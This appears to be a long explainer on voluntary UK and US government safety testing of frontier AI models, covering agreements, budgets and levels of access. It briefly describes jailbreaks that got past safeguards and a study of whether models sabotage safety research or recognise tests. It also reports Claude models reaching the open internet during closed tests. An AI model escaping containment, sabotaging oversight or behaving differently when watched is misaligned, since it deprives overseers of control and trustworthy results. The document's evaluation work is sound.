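# Voluntary government safety inspection of frontier AI models

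## What a voluntary government inspection of an AI model is

Since 2023, government bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested many of the most capable AI models, often before their public release. The companies that build the models agree to the tests, though no law requires them to. The tests mostly cover dangers that governments already treat as national security threats, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

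Two bodies carry out most of these inspections. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American body is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026.

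### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, reports that governments at a May 2024 summit in Seoul defined the term in much the same way, as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The definition contains no fixed size or score, so a model drops out of the category as newer ones overtake it.

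Testers have to choose models before they know what the models can do. The AI Safety Institute (2024) wrote that it could not test every model on the market and chose by estimated risk, looking at the computing power used in training and how widely people would be able to use the model. Computing power is a stand-in for ability because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year of testing, acknowledges that this method could miss other systems that pose a risk.

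Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a model before its developer offers it to the public or to customers. Both governments also test models after release, which is useful because a software update or a newly discovered way of prompting can bring out abilities that nobody saw at launch. But testing before release gives developers a chance to fix problems before any customer uses the model.

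Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give such help anyway, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests. In 2023 Britain's AI Safety Institute and the company Faculty AI tried to get past a language model's safeguards. The institute reported that basic prompting worked immediately and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours.

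Because safeguards can fail, inspectors run two kinds of test. In a capability test, they measure what the model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. In a safeguard test, they restore the safeguards and measure how much effort it takes to defeat them. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous, for now, than a weaker model with none.

Voluntary inspection is testing by a government body that has access only because the developer agreed to give it. Statutory inspection is testing or auditing that the law entitles an authority to demand, with a penalty for refusal. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, compared the US centre for AI with the US road safety agency, which crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. The AI centre prescribes no standards. Its tasks, listed on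 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, include making voluntary agreements with developers and helping industry write voluntary standards.

### One inspection in outline

An inspection starts with an agreement, which may cover a company's future models rather than one specific model. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that set up access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

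Testers do much of the work before they get access to the model. The AI Security Institute describes a form of preregistration, as in medical trials. Staff write down the experiments, the scores they will compare the model with and the rules for marking its answers. They also draft the report, including the kind of headline statement they expect to make, and reviewers approve all of this before anyone connects to the model. They prepare in advance mainly because the model may be close to release by the time they get access. A written plan also makes it harder to change the standard after the results are known. To keep the work secret, each company and each exercise has a code name, and only people on a named list can see the material.

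The developer then gives the testers access to the model. UK AISI considers it important to have two versions: the one that customers will get, and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. Testers need the second because a refusal doesn't show them what the model could do for someone who gets past it. UK AISI also wants to switch the other safeguards on and off, give the model extra training of its own, and talk regularly with the company's engineers about their internal results. These are the testers' stated needs, and a company may grant less. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the US centre says only that developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

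Testing runs from cheap to expensive. The AI Security Institute set out three tiers, which it called a work in progress:

| Tier | What the testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Tailored attempts to bring out the model's full ability, new attack strategies, some work by subject experts | One to two weeks |
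| Elevated | Full expert probing, sometimes trials that compare people working with and without the model | Several weeks |

A worrying or surprising result at one tier triggers the next. Suppose a new model answers more questions about dangerous biology than any earlier model. The testers would then spend a week or two trying to get its best performance, and if the result still worried them, they would bring in specialists for longer tests. This saves effort but relies on the first tier. If the automated tests understate a model's abilities, the deeper tests don't happen, and the institute listed such false negatives as an open question.

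Testers report their findings to the developer, before the model's release if there is time. Useful findings are specific. If a tester describes an attack that defeats a filter, for example, the company can repair the filter. Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked with the two governments in this way, and the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits the companies with sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The government keeps what it has learned about the model's abilities for its own planning, and the public may see some of the findings or none.

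The developer then decides whether to repair the weakness, postpone the launch or go ahead as planned. The closest thing to a stopping rule is a voluntary commitment made at Seoul. According to a UK government press release, 16 companies promised there to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The companies define those thresholds, taking advice from their home governments "as appropriate". An inspector's result may therefore strongly influence the decision, but the company judges whether the model has exceeded a threshold.

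### What the inspector lacks

Inspectors usually have no right to demand a model that a company wants to withhold, or the version without safeguards. This matters less for models that anyone can download, because testing them doesn't require the developer's permission. The US centre, for example, has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released openly in June 2026. Consent matters for unreleased models and safeguard-free versions of commercial models, because the public has no access to them.

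The inspector cannot veto a release either. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that the new institute "is not a regulator" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. The institute has since described itself as "a secondary check". In the US, President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary framework for testing and states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

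The inspector also cannot punish a company that ignores it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the US centre, and that the British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers. Other parts of a government may have their own powers. In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The testing centre is part of that department but, according to Transformer, was only peripherally involved in the decision.

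The inspector also gives no certificate. The British institute says that it does not aim to call any system "safe", because testing methods are too new to support such a verdict, and that it does not guarantee the accuracy of its feedback to developers. If inspectors raise no concerns about a model, one can conclude only that the tests they ran in the time available found nothing they considered serious.

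### Why governments test what developers have already tested

All the large developers examine their own models. The strongest argument for a second examination by a small government office is that it can draw on secret information. To judge whether a model's advice would help somebody build a weapon or break into a power grid, a tester needs to know which steps are difficult and who is trying to take them, and states keep much of that classified. The UK government even claimed that only governments can run evaluations on national security questions. A university or a private auditor could also be independent of the developer, but could not easily get the classified information.

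The claim fits the American centre less well, since its own task is to lead unclassified evaluations. But NIST says that under the agreements of May 2026, evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings.

The second argument for government inspection is independence. In 2023 the British government complained that developers' own safety research followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. A company that has spent heavily on a model also has an interest in finding it fit for sale. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments accepted a role in seeing that external tests take place. The UK government presented this in a press release as a move away from leaving the judgement solely to the companies, but how far this move went is open to doubt. The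 inspector earns nothing from the model's release, but it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company because it depends on the company for the model, the version without safeguards and technical advice about both.

Inspection also gives a state early warning, which is useful even if no developer changes anything. The British institute said its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. In one of its first exercises, its researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% within those two years. That rate of improvement gives a health or security ministry some idea of how long it has to prepare. It is more informative than a single score of 60% on a quiz, which is weak evidence of whether anyone could do harm. Governments also have a competitive interest in inspection. NIST lists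 a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its agreements.

### Informal does not mean unwritten

These arrangements are informal in the sense that no statute backs them, but many are based on signed documents with named parties and a fixed term.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* names the parties and their postal addresses, runs for 36 months from the last signature, and promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It describes itself as voluntary and not legally binding, as do the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* and *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*. The American memoranda of August 2024 were also non-binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic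 Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic also state that they are "without prejudice to any binding agreements". This wording allows for separate enforceable contracts, for example on confidentiality, but does not prove that any exist. Such contracts would make sense, because a company that freely consents to an inspection may still want a legally binding promise that the inspectors will not leak its unreleased product.

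Summit texts are looser than signed memoranda, which at least give both sides a document to cite when a developer does not provide access. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from Bletchley, commits governments and companies to working together on tests before and after release, but does not specify which version of a model a tester should get, or when. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had yet to provide it. Computer Weekly repeated the report in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

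### Timeline

- 1–2 November 2023: At the Bletchley summit, governments and leading AI companies agree to collaborate on safety testing, and the UK launches its AI Safety Institute.
- 21–22 May 2024: At the Seoul summit, 16 companies accept the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- 29 August 2024: The US AI Safety Institute announces its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 3 June 2025: The US institute becomes CAISI, a change that MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates to an announcement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
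- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which, with the renegotiated OpenAI and Anthropic deals, bring in all five major US developers by the count in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary framework with up to 30 days of early government access to certain models.
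- Autumn 2026: CAISI becomes CAISSI, after an order of 29 September that, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page, replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch; the new name appears by 12 October in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

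## The government bodies that inspect and the agreements they sign

The executive branch of each government created both of the main inspection bodies, and no act of Parliament or Congress sets out what either body may demand from a company. Ministers and officials set the inspectors' purpose. Each agreement gives the inspectors access only to what the developer chooses to show them.

### The British institute

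Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes UK AISI as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate is part of a ministry, staffed by civil servants, and has no separate legal identity. Ministers could therefore change UK AISI's priorities, or close it, without new legislation. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has a stronger legal basis because Parliament created it by statute and gave it powers to demand information from companies and to fine them.

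The institute's mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" (DSIT, 2025). Testing models before release serves that mission, as does much other research. According to Civil Service World, the institute also builds research infrastructure and develops ways to reduce the risks it studies.

The institute also has a diplomatic use. In 2026 it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall then told reporters that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from its work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful agents. If a developer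 withdrew access, Britain would therefore lose some of this diplomatic value as well as the test results.

In April 2025 DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26. Six months later DSIT (2025) published plans for £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all, and said in a footnote that the money would "maintain current operations". A flat £60 million buys a little less each year as prices rise.

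The plan lasted about a year. On 24 October 2026 the Treasury announced a package of AI measures in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Budget a few days later confirmed an additional £120 million for UK AISI, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports. Neither that article nor The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the spending period. If DSIT spread the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, the institute would have £100 million a year in total. The same Budget put £40 million into a National Agentic Security Unit, which will work in part of the institute's field by investigating incidents involving rogue AI agents.

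### The American centre

The US centre dates from November 2023. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says an executive order by President Biden established it. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), from ANSI, which coordinates private standards in the US, describes it more loosely as part of NIST's response to that order. ANSI's description fits later events, because the centre survived after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and so evidently did not depend on it.

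The centre's mandate now comes from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, Secretary Howard Lutnick designated the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing, joint research and best practice on commercial AI. The Commerce Department thus describes a body that companies can approach, whereas DSIT describes the British body as one that informs governments. The US centre must also give its government a clear understanding of what the models can do.

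Congress has come closest to giving the centre a legal footing in its directions on how NIST should spend its money. The passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* names the centre and describes its purpose as advancing AI "research, standards, and testing". The directions give the centre no power over developers and do not settle whom it answers to. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* cites two former officials who said the White House now has the centre's staff reporting informally to one of its offices.

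### Checking the budgets

AP reports that the American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both figures are correct, with qualifications.

The text that Congress agreed for the 2026 financial year gives the centre "up to" $10 million, out of at least $55 million that NIST must spend on AI research and measurement. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House asked for full funding in the following year's budget, describes the $10 million simply as allocated. It is safer to read the figure as a maximum for one year than as a guaranteed annual income. The congressional text also mentions expanding NIST's existing AI efforts through the centre, so it does not rule out further support from NIST's other funds.

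Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the additional £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the American ceiling, which matches AP's figure. The £66 million for 2025/26 is nearly nine times the ceiling. The additional British money will widen the gap further unless Congress also raises the ceiling.

The two bodies are about equally small relative to their parent organisations, though. The American centre's $10 million is roughly half of one per cent of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST, and UK AISI's £66 million was about the same share of DSIT's £13.9 billion research budget. Britain spends more on inspection mainly because it placed its inspection body under a much larger budget.

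Budgets also give a rough idea of staff size. AP calls the American centre "tiny" and reports that people have left it. If we assume that one technical employee costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and the British budget for about 320. Real headcounts would be lower in both places, because testers need a lot of computing power and outside specialists, and because UK AISI's budget also covers research unrelated to inspecting particular models.

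By May 2026 the American centre had nonetheless completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST doesn't break the number down, and the same passage mentions post-release assessments and other research, so the evaluations may not all have been inspections before launch.

### TRAINS, or how the centre borrows experts

A small centre in a standards agency can hire people who know how to measure a model, but will find it much harder to hire people who know how a weapons programme fails, and some of what those people know is secret. The centre therefore convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from several agencies.

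According to NIST, evaluators from other agencies may join the centre's tests, and they regularly provide feedback through the taskforce. If a model answers questions about a toxic chemical unusually well, for example, the centre's staff can count the correct answers, and a government chemist can tell them whether the model is explaining the step where most amateurs fail or one that any textbook covers. The chemist may know this from classified records.

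This arrangement also makes the budget comparison less stark, because the centre's $10 million doesn't include the chemist's salary if the chemist's own agency pays it. But borrowed staff have other jobs, and NIST writes only that they "may" take part. The chemist might be unavailable if their agency has an emergency in the same week that a developer finishes a model.

Through TRAINS, a company's agreement with a standards agency can give other parts of the government access to its model. NIST's announcement doesn't list the agencies in the taskforce or specify whether a developer can object to evaluators from one of them. A company might reasonably care about this, because a defence department can be a customer as well as an inspector, and an intelligence agency might want to use the hacking skills that the test is meant to measure.

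### Institutes in other countries

Governments can also share test results with each other. Alder reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* that UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and shared its results with the American institute. The American institute therefore had test results on a leading American model two months before it announced its own agreement with Anthropic that August.

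They could do this because the two governments had signed a memorandum earlier that year. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a plan to develop tests together, share information and exchange expert staff. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* sets out a later, broader technology agreement, which renewed the partnership under the bodies' new names and added work on best practice in measurement and standards.

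Beyond these two countries, most of the documented cooperation concerns methods. According to DSIT's press release *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, UK AISI shares best practice with research bodies in other major economies through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Japan, Singapore and South Korea have their own institutes and belong to the network. Membership gives an institute access to other members' methods, but the institute still needs a developer's consent to apply them to an unreleased model.

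In some countries, including Australia, this work is still at an early stage. In May 2026 Australia signed a memorandum with Britain on sharing expertise about AI risks and the testing of AI systems. Its own AI Safety Institute was then "currently being established", according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026).

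### The American agreements

The US has made two rounds of agreements with developers, and the public knows both mainly through press releases.

The August 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic provide for access to what NIST calls "major new models" and for joint research on how to evaluate capabilities and risks and reduce those risks. In return, ANSI reports, the centre would work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

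Which models the agreements cover depends on the meaning of "major". A company releases many models in a year, some of them smaller or cheaper versions of others. If the company decides which ones count, it can keep an awkward model out of the arrangement by calling it an update. The memoranda may well settle this, but NIST declined to release them. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the reason was "commercial sensitivities" (*OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*, 2024). That is a plausible reason for withholding a launch schedule or details of how a company guards its models, but a less convincing one for withholding the definition of "major new model".

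By May 2026 the centre had renegotiated both memoranda. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", and NIST said the new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. Neither the old nor the new text is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies now grant more access than before or less.

The second round brought in Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST describes these agreements in somewhat more detail than the earlier ones. They cover evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and targeted research. They also provide for sharing information, which NIST expects to lead to "voluntary product improvements". NIST says the drafters left the agreements flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. That flexibility helps when an unforeseen kind of model appears, but it also gives a reluctant company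 more room to argue about what it agreed to.

### The British memoranda

The British government publishes its memoranda in full, but this is only a limited advantage over the American practice because model testing takes up a small part of each. The rest deals with AI in public services, data centres, scientific research and investment. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind memoranda are each signed by a cabinet minister and a chief executive.

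The memorandum that the government and Anthropic signed in February 2025 covers UK AISI in a single bullet point. It says the two sides will "continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems and work together to reduce those risks. Another passage lets the government use Anthropic's Economic Index, which contains data on how people use the company's models. These data help with economic policy but don't show what an unreleased model can do.

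The UK government's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI introduces almost all of its security proposals with the words "this may include", so it does not commit either side to them. These proposals are an expanded partnership with UK AISI, a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and joint work on safeguards.

Google DeepMind went further in December 2025, promising "priority technical access" and an exchange of technical information in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). That information includes signs that AI progress is speeding up and evidence of economic effects and new security risks. The memorandum doesn't define "priority" or "technical access", so the company could arguably keep its promise by letting testers query a model a day before the public can, or by giving them a version without safeguards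 for a month.

On the same day, UK AISI and Google DeepMind announced a separate memorandum on research. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. One topic is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Google DeepMind (2025) adds research on how the emotional bonds people form with AI could harm their wellbeing. UK AISI says the joint research builds on existing testing of models, so the testing began under some earlier understanding.

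The table sets the published terms side by side. The American column relies on descriptions by officials, because the agreements themselves are not public.

| | US agreements | UK–Anthropic | UK–OpenAI | UK–Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models before and after release (2024); evaluation before and after release (2026) | No clause | No clause | "Priority technical access" to frontier models |
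| Confidentiality | Unpublished | No clause | No clause | Data protection only |
| Intellectual property | Unpublished | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Feedback | On possible safety improvements (2024); information-sharing (2026) | Joint work to reduce risks | Joint work to reduce risks; further information-sharing possible | Exchange of technical information |
| Duration | Unpublished | No end date | No end date | 36 months |
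| Early termination | Unpublished | No clause | No clause | No clause |

The empty cells matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose a UK AISI researcher discovers a universal jailbreak in one company's unreleased model that probably also works on a competitor's. The first company would want time to fix its model before the institute told anyone, but the competitor's customers would be safer if the institute warned the competitor at once. None of the three memoranda has a clause on who owns the technique, whom the institute may tell, or when it may publish. The data clause in the Google DeepMind memorandum doesn't help, because it covers privacy law and personal data, not a company's models or a method of attacking them.

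The missing termination clauses are unnecessary because the documents are not binding, so either side can stop cooperating at any time without breaking a contract. Google DeepMind's 36-month term, which should run until about the end of 2028, therefore only indicates how long both sides expect to cooperate. It also sets a date by which they have to discuss terms again, which the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI do not.

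DSIT took more care over procurement. A government that both buys a company's software and tests its models may go easy on the tests, or the company may hope for contracts as a reward for openness. In the Google DeepMind memorandum, the parties therefore agree that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competitive process, and that they don't intend to create a conflict of interest in future purchases. These concerns are plausible, since under the same memorandum the company is to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments. The OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda have only a short sentence stating that they don't prejudice future procurement decisions.

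### Where the working terms probably are

ARY News reports that UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic "and others" to evaluate their models. The published memoranda with the two companies contain no promise of models to evaluate, so the news report either overstates the memoranda or refers to other documents. UK AISI may therefore have firm arrangements with the companies that the memoranda do not show.

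The order of events suggests that other documents exist, or at least an earlier understanding. UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, before it had a published memorandum with any of the three companies. The institute also describes "ongoing voluntary collaborations" with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which its specialists look for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards. A company's lawyers probably wouldn't approve that kind of work based only on a bullet point.

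The American and British governments differ less in openness than it seems. The withheld American memoranda set out the arrangements for sharing the models, according to Nextgov/FCW. The British government has published something closer to a joint political statement, and any rules its testers follow on secrecy and ownership are not public.

US law also provides for a more precise kind of agreement, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which is a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside organisation. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 supplies many of its terms. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay its partner. The government may not disclose trade secrets it receives from the partner, and it can keep commercially sensitive results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. The partner normally owns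 inventions made by its own employees, and the government gets a licence to use them.

Those provisions address two of the empty rows in the table, confidentiality and intellectual property. They would suit a company that worries about leaks but would suit the public less well. Five years is longer than the commercial life of most AI models, so a finding kept secret that long would usually have little practical use by the time it was released.

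The US centre has used this form at least once, in an agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for secure computation. NIST's *Announcement* calls the agreement a CRADA. The two will study privacy-preserving ways of evaluating AI. Secure computation lets two organisations compute a result together without showing each other all their inputs. In principle, a developer could have its model tested without handing it over, and the government could keep its classified questions to itself. The agreement shows that the centre can sign agreements with legal force, but not that any frontier developer has accepted one. OpenMined is not a frontier developer, and the centre's spokesperson called the updated deals with OpenAI and Anthropic "MOUs".

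### Who has signed nothing

Five developers appear in the US centre's announcements: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The most notable absence is Meta, which neither NIST nor Axios lists. The description of the five as all the major American developers is accurate only if Meta is excluded. Meta may have an unannounced agreement, since no rule requires the centre to disclose its agreements.

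Meta did sign a different document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary text on how companies should control their most advanced models. Mark Zuckerberg was one of six executives who signed it on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the others as the heads of Google, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, although the company has agreed to government testing. Meta has no announced agreement on government testing. A report that a company has "signed up" to AI safety in Washington could therefore refer to either kind of agreement.

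No Chinese developer appears on the American list either. The centre has still evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because anyone can download them, but it had no access to them before their public release.

The British list is harder to complete. The government has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but ARY News refers to unnamed "others", which might include Microsoft, xAI or Meta.

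### Private evaluators

Developers also invite private testers. METR, one of the best known, is an American non-profit that measures how long and difficult a task an AI agent can complete on its own. Such groups can hire quickly and don't have to wait for Congress to pass a budget. They can publish without a minister's permission, as far as their agreements with the developers allow.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed to embedding outside evaluators within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same month to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

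A government team usually receives a finished or nearly finished model and has a few weeks at most to examine it. An evaluator embedded in the company for months could watch a dangerous ability emerge during training and learn about models that the company uses internally and never intends to sell. This access is more valuable than it would have seemed two years earlier, because several of the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, before launch.

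The weakness is that, as AP points out, the companies can limit private evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations altogether. A government institute also depends on the company's consent, but a company that shuts it out has to consider how the rest of the government will respond. A non-profit can respond only by going public, which may be difficult for an embedded evaluator who relies on the company for a desk, a computer account and the next contract. Much would depend on the terms, above all on whether the evaluators can publish without the company's approval and whether the company can end the arrangement early.

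Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told AP that the growth of private evaluation leaves government evaluators with an "unclear mission". He asked what role government testing plays if companies run their own tests and hire outsiders to check them. One role is testing models against classified knowledge, which private groups cannot easily do. Some companies also seem to want the government to stay involved. In 2026, OpenAI asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support.

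Under the September accord, companies are to work with a private "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether their safeguards work as intended. According to Hindustan Times, the auditor's reports go to an independent committee of the company's board. The newspaper's description mentions no requirement that the company also send them to the US centre. AP reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies comply.

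## What access inspectors get, to which version of a model, and for how long

An inspector's findings depend on the access the developer gives. Somebody who can only type questions into a finished chatbot learns less about it than somebody who can switch off its filters, read its reasoning or retrain it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers often see a model's answers but not its internals, and have days rather than weeks to work.

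### From the public interface to the weights

The shallowest access is the public interface, which any customer can use. It shows how the product behaves with its safeguards in place, so it suits testers who want to know what help an ordinary user could get. It is a poor guide to what the model can do, because the model may refuse requests. Limits on how many questions an account may send can also leave testers with too few answers for reliable statistics. A government with only this access cannot start testing until the model is on sale.

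Developers can remove that obstacle by switching off the filters around the model or supplying a helpful-only version. Testers still see only the model's answers to their questions, and they can't try every question, so the result depends on how skilfully they prompt. Charnock and colleagues also consider such testing unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

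Governments may not always have had this much access. UK AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and a commentary called *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the institute got only the shallowest access. Anthropic had described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal, and the commentary argued that the company would have mentioned deeper access if it had given any. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn safety filters down or off. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence, but outsiders had no better evidence at the time.

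A tester who can read the chain of thought has a better chance of distinguishing a model that cannot exploit a software flaw from one that can but declines. The written reasoning may also show that a model has recognised a test, which matters if it behaves differently in real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models, one of them a pre-release snapshot, simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company to examine whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real use. The models' answers alone would be weak evidence of whether they could tell the difference. But the chain of thought is not a complete record of the computation behind an answer, so a harmless one doesn't prove that the model is harmless.

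Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples that the tester chooses. It can bring out abilities that prompting alone would miss, so it gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. It is especially relevant when users could also fine-tune the model, either because the company sells fine-tuning or because it publishes the model. If fine-tuning doesn't bring out an ability, the model may still have it, since other examples might have worked.

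At about the same depth of access, a developer can show testers the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs. Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous instruction once in a hundred attempts. A tester who asked ten times would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). With the probabilities, a tester who knew which words to look for could read off the 1% directly.

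The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Full access lets testers observe and alter the signals inside the model as it works, and look for behaviour that their questions didn't trigger. Charnock and colleagues rate this as the most accurate basis for an evaluation and the greatest risk to the developer's security. Testers still can't learn from the weights what data the company trained the model on, or which tools and instructions it will give the finished product.

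Only the developer can supply that information, along with its own test results. The smallest useful disclosure is whether those results contradict the inspector's findings. OpenAI, for example, once assured the private evaluator METR that they did not. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest would include complete transcripts. An inspector who receives only a summary has to trust it, but one with these details could check whether the company had tested only with safeguards switched on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

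### Early versions, late versions and internal use

Testers want plenty of time and the exact version of the model that customers will use, but they can rarely have both. If a developer shares an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during development), testers may have weeks to study it, but the company keeps changing the model. Later training may add abilities they never measured or strengthen refusals they found weak, so early results can understate or overstate the released model's risks.

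If the developer waits until a model is nearly final to give inspectors access, the launch may be only days away. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, build software suited to the model or rerun tests that failed, though they can still find obvious weaknesses with existing methods. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but a model can change a good deal in that time. A sensible compromise would be to test an early version at length and the final version briefly, repeating enough of the earlier tests to show whether the scores have changed.

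Both options treat public release as the start of risk, but a company can use a new model on its own code and research well before then. The American agreements, as NIST describes them, let the government evaluate models before they are publicly available, which sets no deadline for evaluating a model the company already uses internally. A model can also cause trouble during testing. In September 2026 Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during supposedly closed tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

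UK AISI has described a better schedule, with tests at intervals throughout a model's life, including when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks and after large updates. For the tests during training, developers would have to tell the institute about models they had not yet announced and might never announce.

### The joint tests of late 2024

In late 2024, the American and British institutes published two reports on their first joint tests. The results are now out of date, but the reports still describe in unusual detail what inspectors received and what they could do with it.

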